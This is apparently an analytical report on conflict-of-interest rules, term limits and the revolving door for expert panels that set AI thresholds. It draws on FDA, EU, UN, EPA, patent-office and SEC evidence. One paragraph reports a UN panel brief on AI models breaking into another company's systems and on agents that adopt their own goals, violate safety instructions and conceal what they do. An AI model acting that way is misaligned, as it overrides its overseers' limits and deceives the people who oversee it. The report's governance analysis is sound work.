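Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, judged whether votes were right by comparing them with the FDA's final decisions. Members with conflicts of interest were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with the FDA when it approved a drug. A greater tendency to vote yes can't explain much of this difference, because members with and without conflicts voted yes at similar rates. But the result is weak evidence of better judgement, because the FDA sees the committee's vote before it decides, so its decision isn't an independent check. A better test would compare votes with what emerged about each drug's safety years later.

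No study settles whether incompetence or bias does more harm, but some simple arithmetic shows that the answer depends on the size of the panel. Suppose each member estimates the right threshold and the panel takes the average. On a scale of powers of ten, members with ties make random errors of 0.3 (a factor of two) and also aim 0.1 too high, or about 26%. Members without ties have no bias but make random errors of 0.6 (a factor of four). Averaging n independent estimates divides the random part of the squared error by n and leaves the shared bias unchanged. The expected squared errors are therefore:

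- with ties: 0.1² + 0.3²/n
- without ties: 0.6²/n

| Members | Typical error with ties | Typical error without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 4.0 |
| 3 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 2.2 |
| 27 | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.3 |
| 60 | Factor of 1.28 | Factor of 1.20 |

On these invented figures, competence matters more than freedom from bias on a panel of three, but less on a panel of 60. The assumption that the random errors are independent is weak. If none of the members without ties know how fast training methods are improving, they may all make the same mistake, and a bigger panel won't correct it.

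A public body can also prohibit some industry ties without losing any knowledge. Investments made up 30% of committee members' conflicts in the study by Lurie and colleagues, and owning shares in a company doesn't teach someone how its products work. In the 2007 study for the FDA, the value of members' conflicts was almost uncorrelated with their expertise. The competence argument, even if right about people who have worked on recent models, is not a reason to appoint shareholders.

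### The ozone panel

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the most favourable example for industry experts. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosols, and halons, used to put out fires. In 1990 governments set up the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to advise them on alternatives. Its committees cover particular uses and include members who know the industries from the inside. For example, a co-chair of the fire-suppression committee is a vice president of a consultancy that does halon-related work for governments and companies, according to a declaration published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Members must renew these declarations every year, as UNEP's *TEAP members* shows.

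The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s and only to freeze their use of halons. In 1990 governments agreed to end both by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the dates forward to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, with exemptions for essential uses. People who credit the panel argue that its engineers gave governments the confidence to tighten the limits. An engineer who has already replaced a CFC solvent in one factory can tell a government how long the change took and what went wrong.

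The timing fits that account but doesn't prove it. Evidence of damage to the ozone layer was also growing in those years, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market, so governments might have acted as quickly without the panel.

Three conditions made industry experts more useful and less risky there than they might be elsewhere. Some companies gained from an early ban because they could sell substitutes. Rival companies also took part, so an expert who said that CFCs were irreplaceable for some use might face a competitor who had replaced them. And governments, not the panel, decided to phase out the chemicals and set the deadlines. Progress was slower for methyl bromide, a pesticide for which many growers had no good substitute, and some countries kept exemptions for years after the official phase-out date.

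### Which of these conditions hold for AI thresholds

The condition about substitutes mostly does not hold for AI. A developer can get below a compute threshold by training an equally capable model more efficiently, but this makes nobody safer. By contrast, CFC substitutes did much less damage to the ozone layer, although some were powerful greenhouse gases that governments later had to restrict too. Companies that sell safety tests would gain if more models had to be tested, so their experts might usefully challenge a developer that called testing impractical. Those experts would also have reason to exaggerate what their companies' tests can do.

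Rival developers could serve on an AI panel or testify to it, but they would have little reason to contradict one another about a threshold increase that freed them all from duties. Even when their interests conflicted, trade secrets would limit what they could say. An engineer may know from experience that a rival's estimate of its training efficiency is wrong but be unable to explain why without revealing their own employer's methods.

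Laws differ in whether someone other than the experts decides what a threshold is for. The EU's AI Act is vague about what its threshold should track, so an expert who advises on the number may also be choosing its purpose. Experts with industry ties are a safer source of advice on practical matters, such as how to count the computation used in fine-tuning or how much notice developers need, than on how much risk the public should accept.

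### Impartial as a group

Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the AI Act, made a version of the competence argument in October 2025, before the Commission announced the EU panel's members. Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the best AI researchers often have contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to look for flaws in models. Zenner considers this acceptable if a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel "is impartial as a group".

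The drug studies give this some support when the whole panel votes. Pham-Kanter estimated that a tie to the sponsor makes a member about 10 percentage points more likely to vote in the sponsor's favor, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. If 15 of the EU panel's 60 members had ties with a similar effect, those ties would add only about 1.5 votes to the developers' side.

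However, only three members may read a developer's documents. If the Commission chose them at random from a panel where 15 members had ties, the chance that at least two of the three had ties would be 15%. Zenner's condition should therefore apply to each group of three as well as to the whole panel.

Governments can also narrow the choice of experts. Zenner complains that member states secured at least one seat each and reserved 80% of the seats for experts from the EU and four neighbouring countries. Such quotas may make a panel less competent, as a ban on industry ties may, but they do not reduce industry bias. A member chosen for nationality may also feel some loyalty to a national champion.

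Removing industry representatives doesn't guarantee independence from the government. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove them from its committees where the law allowed, to reduce perceived industry influence. A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) said that by December the agency had cancelled nearly all committee meetings and had instead convened ad hoc panels with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest on topics that the administration favoured.

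## Conflict-of-interest rules and their gaps

Most public bodies restrict ties between experts and industry without banning them all, by combining four kinds of rule. Disclosure requires experts to report their ties, usually in public. Recusal keeps experts out of decisions that their ties could affect. Exclusion bars people with certain ties from joining the body. A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving from a company to the body that regulates it, or from that body to the company.

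| Rule | Bias it can reach | Bias it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Bias from any tie that experts must report, if readers know how to allow for it | Bias that readers can't estimate, or notice but don't correct for |
| Recusal | Bias from a tie to one company, in decisions about that company | Bias in decisions that affect every company |
| Exclusion | Bias from current pay, contracts or shares | Bias from ties that ended before the term or will begin after it |
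| Cooling-off period | Loyalty to a recent employer, or hope of a job soon after serving | Shares kept after leaving, or an outlook that outlasts the waiting period |

None of these rules covers bias that comes from a person's own opinions rather than from a financial or other tie. A researcher with no financial ties may still be sure that AI models are harmless, or that they will soon be catastrophic. Excluding everyone with a firm opinion would exclude most of the people who have thought much about the subject.

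Recusal also works less well for thresholds than for drugs. A cardiologist who consults for one drug company can sit out the votes on that company's products and vote on the rest. A threshold applies to every developer, so an expert with a tie to any of them has a conflict at every threshold review, and recusal would exclude them from the panel's most important work.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

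Disclosure is the easiest of the four rules to adopt and the most common. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which disclosure backfired. Some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Others advised them, and these advisers could study the jar up close and knew the range in which its value lay.

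Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Estimators who knew took roughly $6 off the advice, compared with a little over $3 for those who didn't, so the extra discount didn't offset the extra $4 of exaggeration. Advisers earned the most, and estimators the least, when the conflict was disclosed.

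Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they hear, or because they feel freer to exaggerate after giving fair warning. The estimators knew exactly how their advisers were paid but still corrected too little. This is a problem for the theory of cheap talk, in which a panel that knows how biased a developer is corrects for that bias perfectly.

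Later experiments suggest that the effect depends a good deal on the setting. The same three researchers found a similar effect in 2011 when the task was to estimate house prices. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt reported in 2010 that it weakened or disappeared when people had experience of the task or advisers had a reputation to protect. In a 2014 study, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict tended to turn it down, so that they had nothing to declare. This may be the best argument for disclosure on an expert panel, because a scientist who hopes to serve can decline a consulting contract years beforehand.

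Panel members also have advantages over the estimators, because they know one another, meet repeatedly and can often check a colleague's figures. The experiment is most relevant where they can't check. On the EU's Scientific Panel, at most three members may read a developer's documents, and the others must decide how far to trust those three. Knowing that one of the three has a developer's grant doesn't help the others judge whether the figures are 5% or 50% too favourable.

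### What the European rules cover

The European Commission's regulation on the Scientific Panel uses both exclusion and disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. Under Article 10, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their two-year term, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence". The phrase might describe all such contracts, or it might limit the ban to those that could affect independence. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omits the phrase and applies the ban from the day of application, so the Commission seems to have intended to ban all such contracts.

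The ban covers employees and contractors of any "provider", a term that includes companies that will never come near a compute threshold. A consultant to a firm that sells software for reading X-rays therefore could not serve. Someone with €500,000 of shares in a leading developer apparently could, because owning shares doesn't make a person an employee or, in the ordinary sense, a contractor.

Candidates must report ties outside the ban in a declaration of interests. They must list jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal work from the past five years for organizations with an interest in the panel's field. They must also list research support, patents, seats on decision-making bodies, and occasions when they gave expert evidence for someone or represented an interest. They must declare shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company or carrying at least 5% of its votes. They must also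 report any interest they know of held by a spouse, parent or child that others could see as undermining the candidate's independence.

Commission officials decide whether a candidate's declared interest creates a conflict for the work in question. If it does, they can reject the candidate, or appoint them but keep them out of certain meetings, drafting, discussions or votes.

Suppose a researcher applies a week after leaving a developer. The job appears on the declaration, but neither Article 10 nor the call sets a cooling-off period, so the researcher can join the panel and return to the developer the day after the term ends. Members must report "upcoming activities", which would seem to cover a job they had accepted but probably not an informal conversation about one.

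An applicant who owns €9,900 of shares in each of six developers can leave all €59,400 out of the financial part of the form, because no single holding reaches €10,000. A larger holding would appear there, but the form has no separate column for its value, so an €11,000 holding could look much like one worth €11 million. Former employees are an awkward case because they may hold shares or options in a private company that are hard to value and harder to sell. California's SB 1047 would have barred its board members from having any financial interest in a regulated developer.

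Whether a professional model tester can serve depends on who their contract is with. A self-employed tester whom a developer pays directly can't serve, but an employee of a testing company can, even if the developer is the company's only client. That employee arguably has more to lose, since the company might close if the developer left, while a self-employed tester can look for other work.

The fourth applicant is a professor whose laboratory is funded by a developer's grant. The developer has usually signed the grant agreement with the university, in which case the professor has no contract with the developer and can serve. The professor must still declare the grant on the form, which covers support for the candidate and for "the research entity to which you belong". Read literally, that phrase could cover a whole university. A philosopher would then have to answer "yes" because the computer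 science department once accepted free computing from a developer. If nearly every academic has to answer "yes", readers can learn something only from the details given with the answer.

### Who applies the rules, and for how long anyone can check

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, which run the panel's secretariat, also manage its members' conflicts of interest. The panel writes its own rules of procedure, but only on the secretariat's proposal and with its agreement. The AI Office may dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules.

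This is a reasonable defence against developers, because the AI Office has no obvious motive to protect a member who is secretly working for one. It gives less protection to a member who criticizes the Commission. An official could decide that an old grant creates a conflict and remove that member from the drafting of an opinion on the threshold. The regulation's list of what the secretariat must publish includes members' names, declarations and opinions, but not recusals or the reasons for them. There is no public sign that officials have misused this power.

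The Commission publishes a member's declaration only while that member serves, and it keeps the personal data from the selection process only for the panel's term. It has good privacy reasons for this, particularly where declarations name relatives. But researchers who studied how FDA advisers voted used records covering up to 15 years. Anyone who wanted to do a similar study of the EU panel in 2036 would have to start saving the declarations now.

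### The sixty members

The selection of the 60 members on the European Commission's list closely followed the nationality rules. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, and seven (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have the maximum of three. Norway and Iceland have one each, which brings the total from the European Economic Area to 49, one more than the minimum of four-fifths. The other 11 are two each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

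The limit of three members per country spreads any national loyalties widely. If all three members from one country wanted to protect a local developer, they would have 5% of the votes.

The Commission's page about the panel provides the members' biographies and declarations in a single document, with no totals for each kind of interest. Most people who know advanced AI well should have something to declare, because the forms cover five years and include broad questions about research support and unpaid posts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) mentions industry among the members' areas of experience. A table showing how many members had declared shares, past employment or research support, and from what kind of organization, would let the public judge the panel's balance without going through individual careers.

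### Developers' money in universities

Before the panel existed, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, wanted a stricter approach. In a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it warned that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It argued that the Commission therefore could not "actively manage" conflicts, as the AI Act requires, and would have to avoid them entirely. Experts with conflicts could sit on the separate Advisory Forum, where industry already has a place.

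The letter's best argument is probably its legal one. A developer could challenge a decision in court if the panel that advised on it was not objectively impartial, and a pharmaceutical company had won such a case in March 2024. A single careless appointment could therefore let a developer overturn a sound decision, even if the appointee's ties did not favour developers. For example, a company that the Commission had designated on the panel's advice might object that the rapporteur depended on a foundation campaigning for tighter rules.

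The letter is less convincing on how easy a complete ban would be. It quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the senior US antitrust official, who said that in many fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". It then says the Commission "will not find it difficult" to fill the panel, because the Commission and the member states fund the best academics. If neutral academics are rare, filling 60 seats with them should be hard. Academics funded by the Commission may take no money from developers, but they have a reason not to annoy the Commission.

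A compromise would be to apply the strictest standard only to the few people who do the most influential work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested something similar for the UN panel, with a separate industry advisory council and no more than three experts with industry ties in any working group. On the EU panel, the Commission could require that the rapporteur and the two contributors on a threshold review have received no money from developers in the previous five years, either directly or through their laboratories. Finding three such people among the panel's 60 members would be much easier than filling the whole panel with them.

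### The dispute over the UN's panel

The Oxford group was advising on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that assesses research and has no power over any threshold. For this panel, governments took nearly the opposite approach to conflicts of interest from the EU's. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and members to keep disclosing them throughout a three-year term. It bars UN employees from membership but not developers' employees.

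An earlier draft by the United Nations (2025) encouraged disclosure of "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The final text requires disclosure but omits those three adjectives.

The nominees to the UN panel included a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Neither could have joined the EU panel while in that job. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counted four members whose main position was at a large American technology company. It added that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so the resolution left open how its rules of procedure would be written.

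Some of the objections concerned ties to governments. According to the United Nations, Ukraine abstained in the vote to appoint the members and raised a possible conflict of interest over the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said this expert had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. A conflict-of-interest rule limited to ties with developers would not cover such links.

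In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. The report also contained no declarations of interests from individual members. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They wanted published declarations, a standing committee to decide on recusals, and pooled funding so that nobody could link one government's money to one piece of work.

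They also described how other international bodies handle declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Confidentiality protects experts' privacy, and a good committee may judge conflicts better than the public would, but outsiders can't check its decisions.

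The dispute grew in September. On the 21st, the UN Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel's gravest concern was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

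Before the dispute, the UN had maintained in its *FAQ* that disclosing interests and serving in a personal capacity help keep members' advice impartial. The panel's findings do not need UN approval. Kahl (2026) adds in *One Expert, Many Seats* that candidates' declarations were assessed before nomination and that recusals were agreed where necessary, and cites this as an example of good practice.

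A body that asks 40 experts about their interests should expect some to have conflicts, and the important question is how it handles them. If the UN published the declarations and recusals, outsiders could check whether any member with a relevant tie had worked on the brief.

It's also hard to know how such ties would influence a panel. A donor with a stake in OpenAI might prefer a gentler brief than the one the panel wrote. A donor with a stake only in a rival might welcome a harsh one, and so might a donor who worries about AI risk, regardless of its effect on their investments. Some donors may fit more than one of these descriptions. The brief's severity is therefore weak evidence that nobody was protecting OpenAI, and no evidence about whether the other two motives played a part.

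A related problem, according to Kahl, is that institutions usually check one appointment at a time. Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN's. He was also on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research-funding programme that awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. The British government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but it didn't answer a question about what interests board members had declared. Kahl treats these as questions for the institutions, not as allegations against Bengio. For thresholds, overlapping membership mostly affects how much weight to give agreement between panels. If the EU panel cited a UN brief in support of a lower threshold, the brief would come from a panel that shares a member with it.

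### A standard for outside evaluators

A revising body that relies on outside evaluators for its evidence also takes on their conflicts of interest. Several of these evaluators belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. After Bak-Coleman criticized forum members' ties to the AI industry in a post, people involved in the forum pointed to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued on 3 December that AEF-1 has large gaps.

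One gap concerns timing. The AEF-1 checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier years too; *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives a recent example from METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time.

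That example comes from METR's own published disclosures, so METR did not hide the discussions. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, which a reasonable evaluator would read to include a job offer. But people filling in a long checklist tend to answer the specific questions. A question covering the past five years and any current job discussions would add one line to the checklist.

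The other gap that Bak-Coleman describes in detail is that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests its model, but does not expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

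Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the experts who write their medical guidelines. They treat a tie to a competing company as relevant, and an expert with such a tie may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. The rule would make sense for assessments of a single developer's model, but less so for threshold reviews, where rival developers may want the same outcome.

Bak-Coleman's remaining objections are harder to address with better wording. Evaluators may fear that the developer won't invite them back if they publish an unwelcome finding. Their donors may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, perhaps without the evaluators' knowledge. A contract that guaranteed several years of access regardless of findings would reduce the first problem but not remove it, because the contract would eventually end.

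### How conflict rules can themselves be used for influence

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), issued a directive barring anyone with a current EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. Pruitt pointed out that members of three committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years, and argued that people who depended on the agency could not advise it independently.

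The worry had some basis, because a scientist who needs another grant may hesitate to criticize the agency that awards it. But the directive exempted state, local and tribal agencies that received EPA grants, and it placed no new restriction on scientists who worked for the companies the EPA regulates. Whatever Pruitt intended, the rule made committees likely to keep industry scientists and lose academics, who had to choose between their grants and their seats.

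Environmental and scientific groups sued. In February 2020 a federal court in New York found the directive unlawful because the EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier policy, and in April the court struck it down. A federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar conclusion that month in a separate case. Neither court ruled that such a ban would always be unlawful. By then the directive had influenced appointments for more than two years.

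The Irish Council for Civil Liberties regarded public funding as a sign of an academic's independence, while Pruitt regarded it as a conflict of interest. Both views have some merit, so a body that writes such rules can choose whichever view suits it. The EU regulation bans contracts with AI companies but not grants from foundations or governments. That difference is defensible, since only the companies bear the direct costs of a threshold, but the Commission should have to justify it. It should certainly have to explain any later change that disqualified people with one kind of funding just before a threshold review.

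Developers could exploit strict rules too. On the EU panel, an alert about a model needs a simple majority of the members. If recused members still count towards the total, each recusal has the same effect as a vote against. With 12 members recused, an alert would need 31 votes from the remaining 48 (65%), and with 30 recused it could not pass at all. A developer that funded laboratories at enough members' universities might block an alert through recusals alone. Companies in legal disputes sometimes use a similar tactic, consulting several leading law firms so that their opponents can't hire them.

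### Which gaps drafting can close

Many of these gaps come from a missing or badly chosen phrase, and the Commission could close them without rewriting the AI Act.

| Gap in the EU rules | Possible clause | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders may serve | Members sell any direct holdings in general-purpose AI developers within 90 days of appointment | Former employees may be unable to sell private shares and would have to withdraw from threshold work |
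| Testers whom developers pay through an employer may serve | The ban extends to anyone whose employer gets more than 10% of its income from developers | Excludes some of the people who know current models best |
| Members may join straight from a developer | No drafting on thresholds for a year after leaving one | The member's knowledge is a year older when they start |
| Declarations need not show amounts | Members choose from bands, such as €10,000 to €50,000 | Some loss of privacy |
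| Recusals can block an alert | Only members who may vote count towards the majority | A very small group might decide, so the rule needs a minimum number of voters |
| The public may never learn of recusals | The secretariat publishes each one with a short reason | Little, unless the reason reveals a trade secret |
| The AI Office judges the panel's conflicts | An ethics officer from outside the AI Office decides | Another appointment for someone to influence |

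The percentages and periods in these clauses are only starting points. Publishing recusals and changing how the panel counts votes seem worth doing immediately, because they take almost no effort and exclude nobody. The shareholding rule is nearly as easy to justify, since an expert loses no knowledge by selling shares. The limit on an employer's income is most likely to damage the panel, so the Commission could try it first on the three people who draft and read documents for a threshold review.

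Better drafting of the rules can do much less about members' hopes and beliefs. A member may expect a developer to offer them a job in three years without having discussed it, so there is no offer to declare. Members may also have absorbed a developer's or a safety group's view of risk from friends. They can't declare a donor's investments if the donor keeps them private, but a law could require organizations that fund a member's work to report their stakes in AI developers directly to the Commission.

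## Fixed terms, rotation and movement between regulator and industry

A public body can limit how long its experts serve, which companies they deal with and where they work next. These limits are meant to weaken experts' hopes of a job with a developer and the loyalties that build up over years of contact.

"Rotation" can mean replacing a committee's members after fixed terms or reassigning an agency's officials from one company to another. Fixed terms stop a small group from running a committee for decades, and they limit what a developer gains by winning over one member. Reassigning officials is meant to stop someone who sees the same developer's staff every week from coming to think like them. A body can adopt one practice without the other. For example, a panel could replace every member every two years and still assign one expert to the same developer for the full two years.

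### Terms on the EU panel

Members of the EU's Scientific Panel serve for two years "with the possibility of renewals", and the European Commission set no limit on the number of renewals. The only term limit applies to the chair and vice-chair, who can serve at most two terms in those posts. By contrast, SB 1047 would have limited members of California's board to eight consecutive years.

All 60 terms end together in mid-2028, because anyone who replaces a dismissed member serves only the rest of that member's term. The Commission could then keep the whole panel, replace all of it, or drop only the members who had annoyed it. Anyone who wants another term therefore has a reason to avoid annoying the Commission. A single six-year term would remove that incentive, but members who did little work would stay longer.

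### Replacing a third of the panel at a time

If the panel instead replaced 20 of its 60 members every two years, starting with the longest-serving, the Commission would have to draw lots among the original members to decide who left first, because all 60 began together.

| Time since the panel began | Average experience just before replacement | Average experience just after | Original members remaining |
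|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 40 |
| 4 years | 3.3 years | 2.0 years | 20 |
| 6 years | 4.0 years | 2.0 years | 0 |

The last original members leave after six years. From then on, each new cycle starts with 20 newcomers, 20 members with two years' experience and 20 with four, so members average two years' experience.

If the 20 who leave were instead a random third of the whole panel each time, about 27 original members would remain after four years, 18 after six and one after 20. Average experience just after a replacement would eventually settle at four years rather than two, but a few people would serve for decades, which fixed terms are supposed to prevent. The EU's current rules could produce something similar if about a third of the members happened to leave at each renewal.

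An average of two years' service can be enough on a panel of this size, because not every member needs to remember the last review. If the Commission picked three members at random to read a developer's documents, the chance that all three were newcomers would be about 3%.

Narrow specialties are harder to maintain. Suppose six members know how to audit compute records, and only 12 people in Europe, including those six, have this skill, are free of disqualifying ties and would agree to serve. If two of the six leave every cycle and nobody may return, the other six will all have joined by year six, leaving no one to appoint in year eight unless more people learn the skill by then. The nationality rules add to the problem, since a small country with one seat would have to find a new expert every six years. Letting former members return after a cycle away would solve most of this.

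When members leave, a panel loses more memory than skill. Newcomers may well know more about current training methods than someone appointed six years earlier, but they won't remember why the panel chose its last threshold, or that a developer's forecast in an earlier review was badly wrong. A developer could then repeat an argument that the panel had already rejected. Good written records would help, though they seldom show which members had doubts.

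### Moving officials between developers

A threshold review covers every developer at once, so rotating people between developers matters mostly for those who gather evidence from individual companies, such as AI Office staff or embedded evaluators. The Commission assigns panel members to each task by expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. No rule prevents it from sending the same person to the same developer every time, and whoever went last time will often fit those criteria best.

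Rotation would take up a good deal of officials' working time. If an official needs six months to learn a developer's records and software, they would spend a quarter of their time learning if they moved every two years, or a tenth if they moved every five. An agency could assign two people to each developer and move one at a time, so that someone always knew the company, but few agencies have enough qualified staff for that. However, an official who has seen training runs at three companies can compare them, which is useful when setting a threshold for all of them.

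### Two predictions about officials who may leave

Officials who hope to work in industry might go easy on future employers, or they might be stricter than their colleagues to show that they know the rules well and can handle difficult cases. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls these the "rent-seeking" and "human capital" hypotheses. Which one holds should depend on whether companies hire officials for their contacts inside the agency, which gives officials a reason to be friendly, or for their expertise, which gives them a reason to develop it.

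### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

There is good evidence of leniency at the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide which inventions get patents. Law firms file most applications, and many examiners later join those firms. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and the firms that filed them. Examiners granted between 8.5 and 11.9 more patents per 100 applications to firms that later hired them than to other firms, an increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The lowest estimate compares each examiner's decisions across firms and adjusts for some firms winning more patents from all examiners.

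An innocent explanation is that examiners came to admire firms that filed good applications, and later applied to work there. Several other results make this less likely:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about five grants per 100 applications in the strictest comparison. These were firms they might have joined but didn't.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
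- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
- Later patents cited those granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners had accepted weaker inventions.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this implies explicit deals. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why there may be none. A bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but even without one, officials and companies can learn from past hiring what behaviour tends to lead to a job.

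The patent study also provides indirect evidence on rotation between companies. The office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit, so examiners couldn't choose whose applications they handled, but they still favoured future employers. Rotation may weaken an official's friendships with one company's staff, but it probably does little to reduce the hope of a job at one of several companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann didn't compare random assignment with a system in which each examiner dealt with the same firms for years, so the favouritism might have been worse without random assignment.

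### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces American securities law. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 of its lawyers, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms, which might represent the companies the SEC pursues.

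The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether they charged the company's chief executive personally. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger amounts than other lawyers. The two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

The contrast was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers who went on to a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% higher damages at the SEC than lawyers who went to a typical firm. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. These results are the opposite of what the rent-seeking hypothesis predicts.

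Better lawyers might simply win more cases and get more job offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and point out that lawyers who joined non-specialist firms were not unusually tough. This weakens that explanation, but specialist firms face SEC lawyers in court and may be the best at spotting talented ones, so ability could still explain part of the result.

The study also found that, on some measures, SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were less tough if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if they joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study covers only cases that the SEC had already decided to bring, so it would not include a lawyer who helped a future employer by quietly dropping an investigation. It also does not cover rule-making, which is what revising a threshold involves.

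### How both studies could be right

The SEC study mostly compares the toughness of lawyers who leave with that of lawyers who stay, while the patent study compares an examiner's treatment of a future employer with the same examiner's treatment of other firms. Suppose an official who plans to leave fines most companies $12 million for an offence that colleagues would punish with $10 million, but fines a likely employer's clients only $11 million. The official is tougher than colleagues but still favours the likely employer's clients.

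SEC lawyers and patent examiners also do different work. SEC lawyers argue cases against the firms that may hire them, so those firms can see how good they are. A patent examiner's supervisor approves most decisions with little scrutiny, and a law firm has more obvious reasons to like an examiner who grants its applications than one who rejects them. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise concludes that the effects vary between agencies. Even for the SEC alone, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on departing staff inconclusive.

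Evidence on people who move from industry into government is mixed too. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. But McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports that Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee found SEC reviewers hired from industry were less likely to flag errors in some companies' accounts. Their work suggests that a cooling-off period for new regulators might be worthwhile.

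The human capital hypothesis is most plausible for officials who check developers' figures. An official who noticed that a company had left half of its reinforcement learning out of its compute count would impress other developers. Arguing for a lower threshold demonstrates much less technical skill and could cost every likely employer money. The patent study therefore seems the better guide to how career ambitions might affect the choice of threshold. Researchers could not repeat that study on a threshold panel, because each of the panel's decisions applies to every developer, but decisions to designate individual models might eventually provide enough data.

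### Moves between AI institutes and developers

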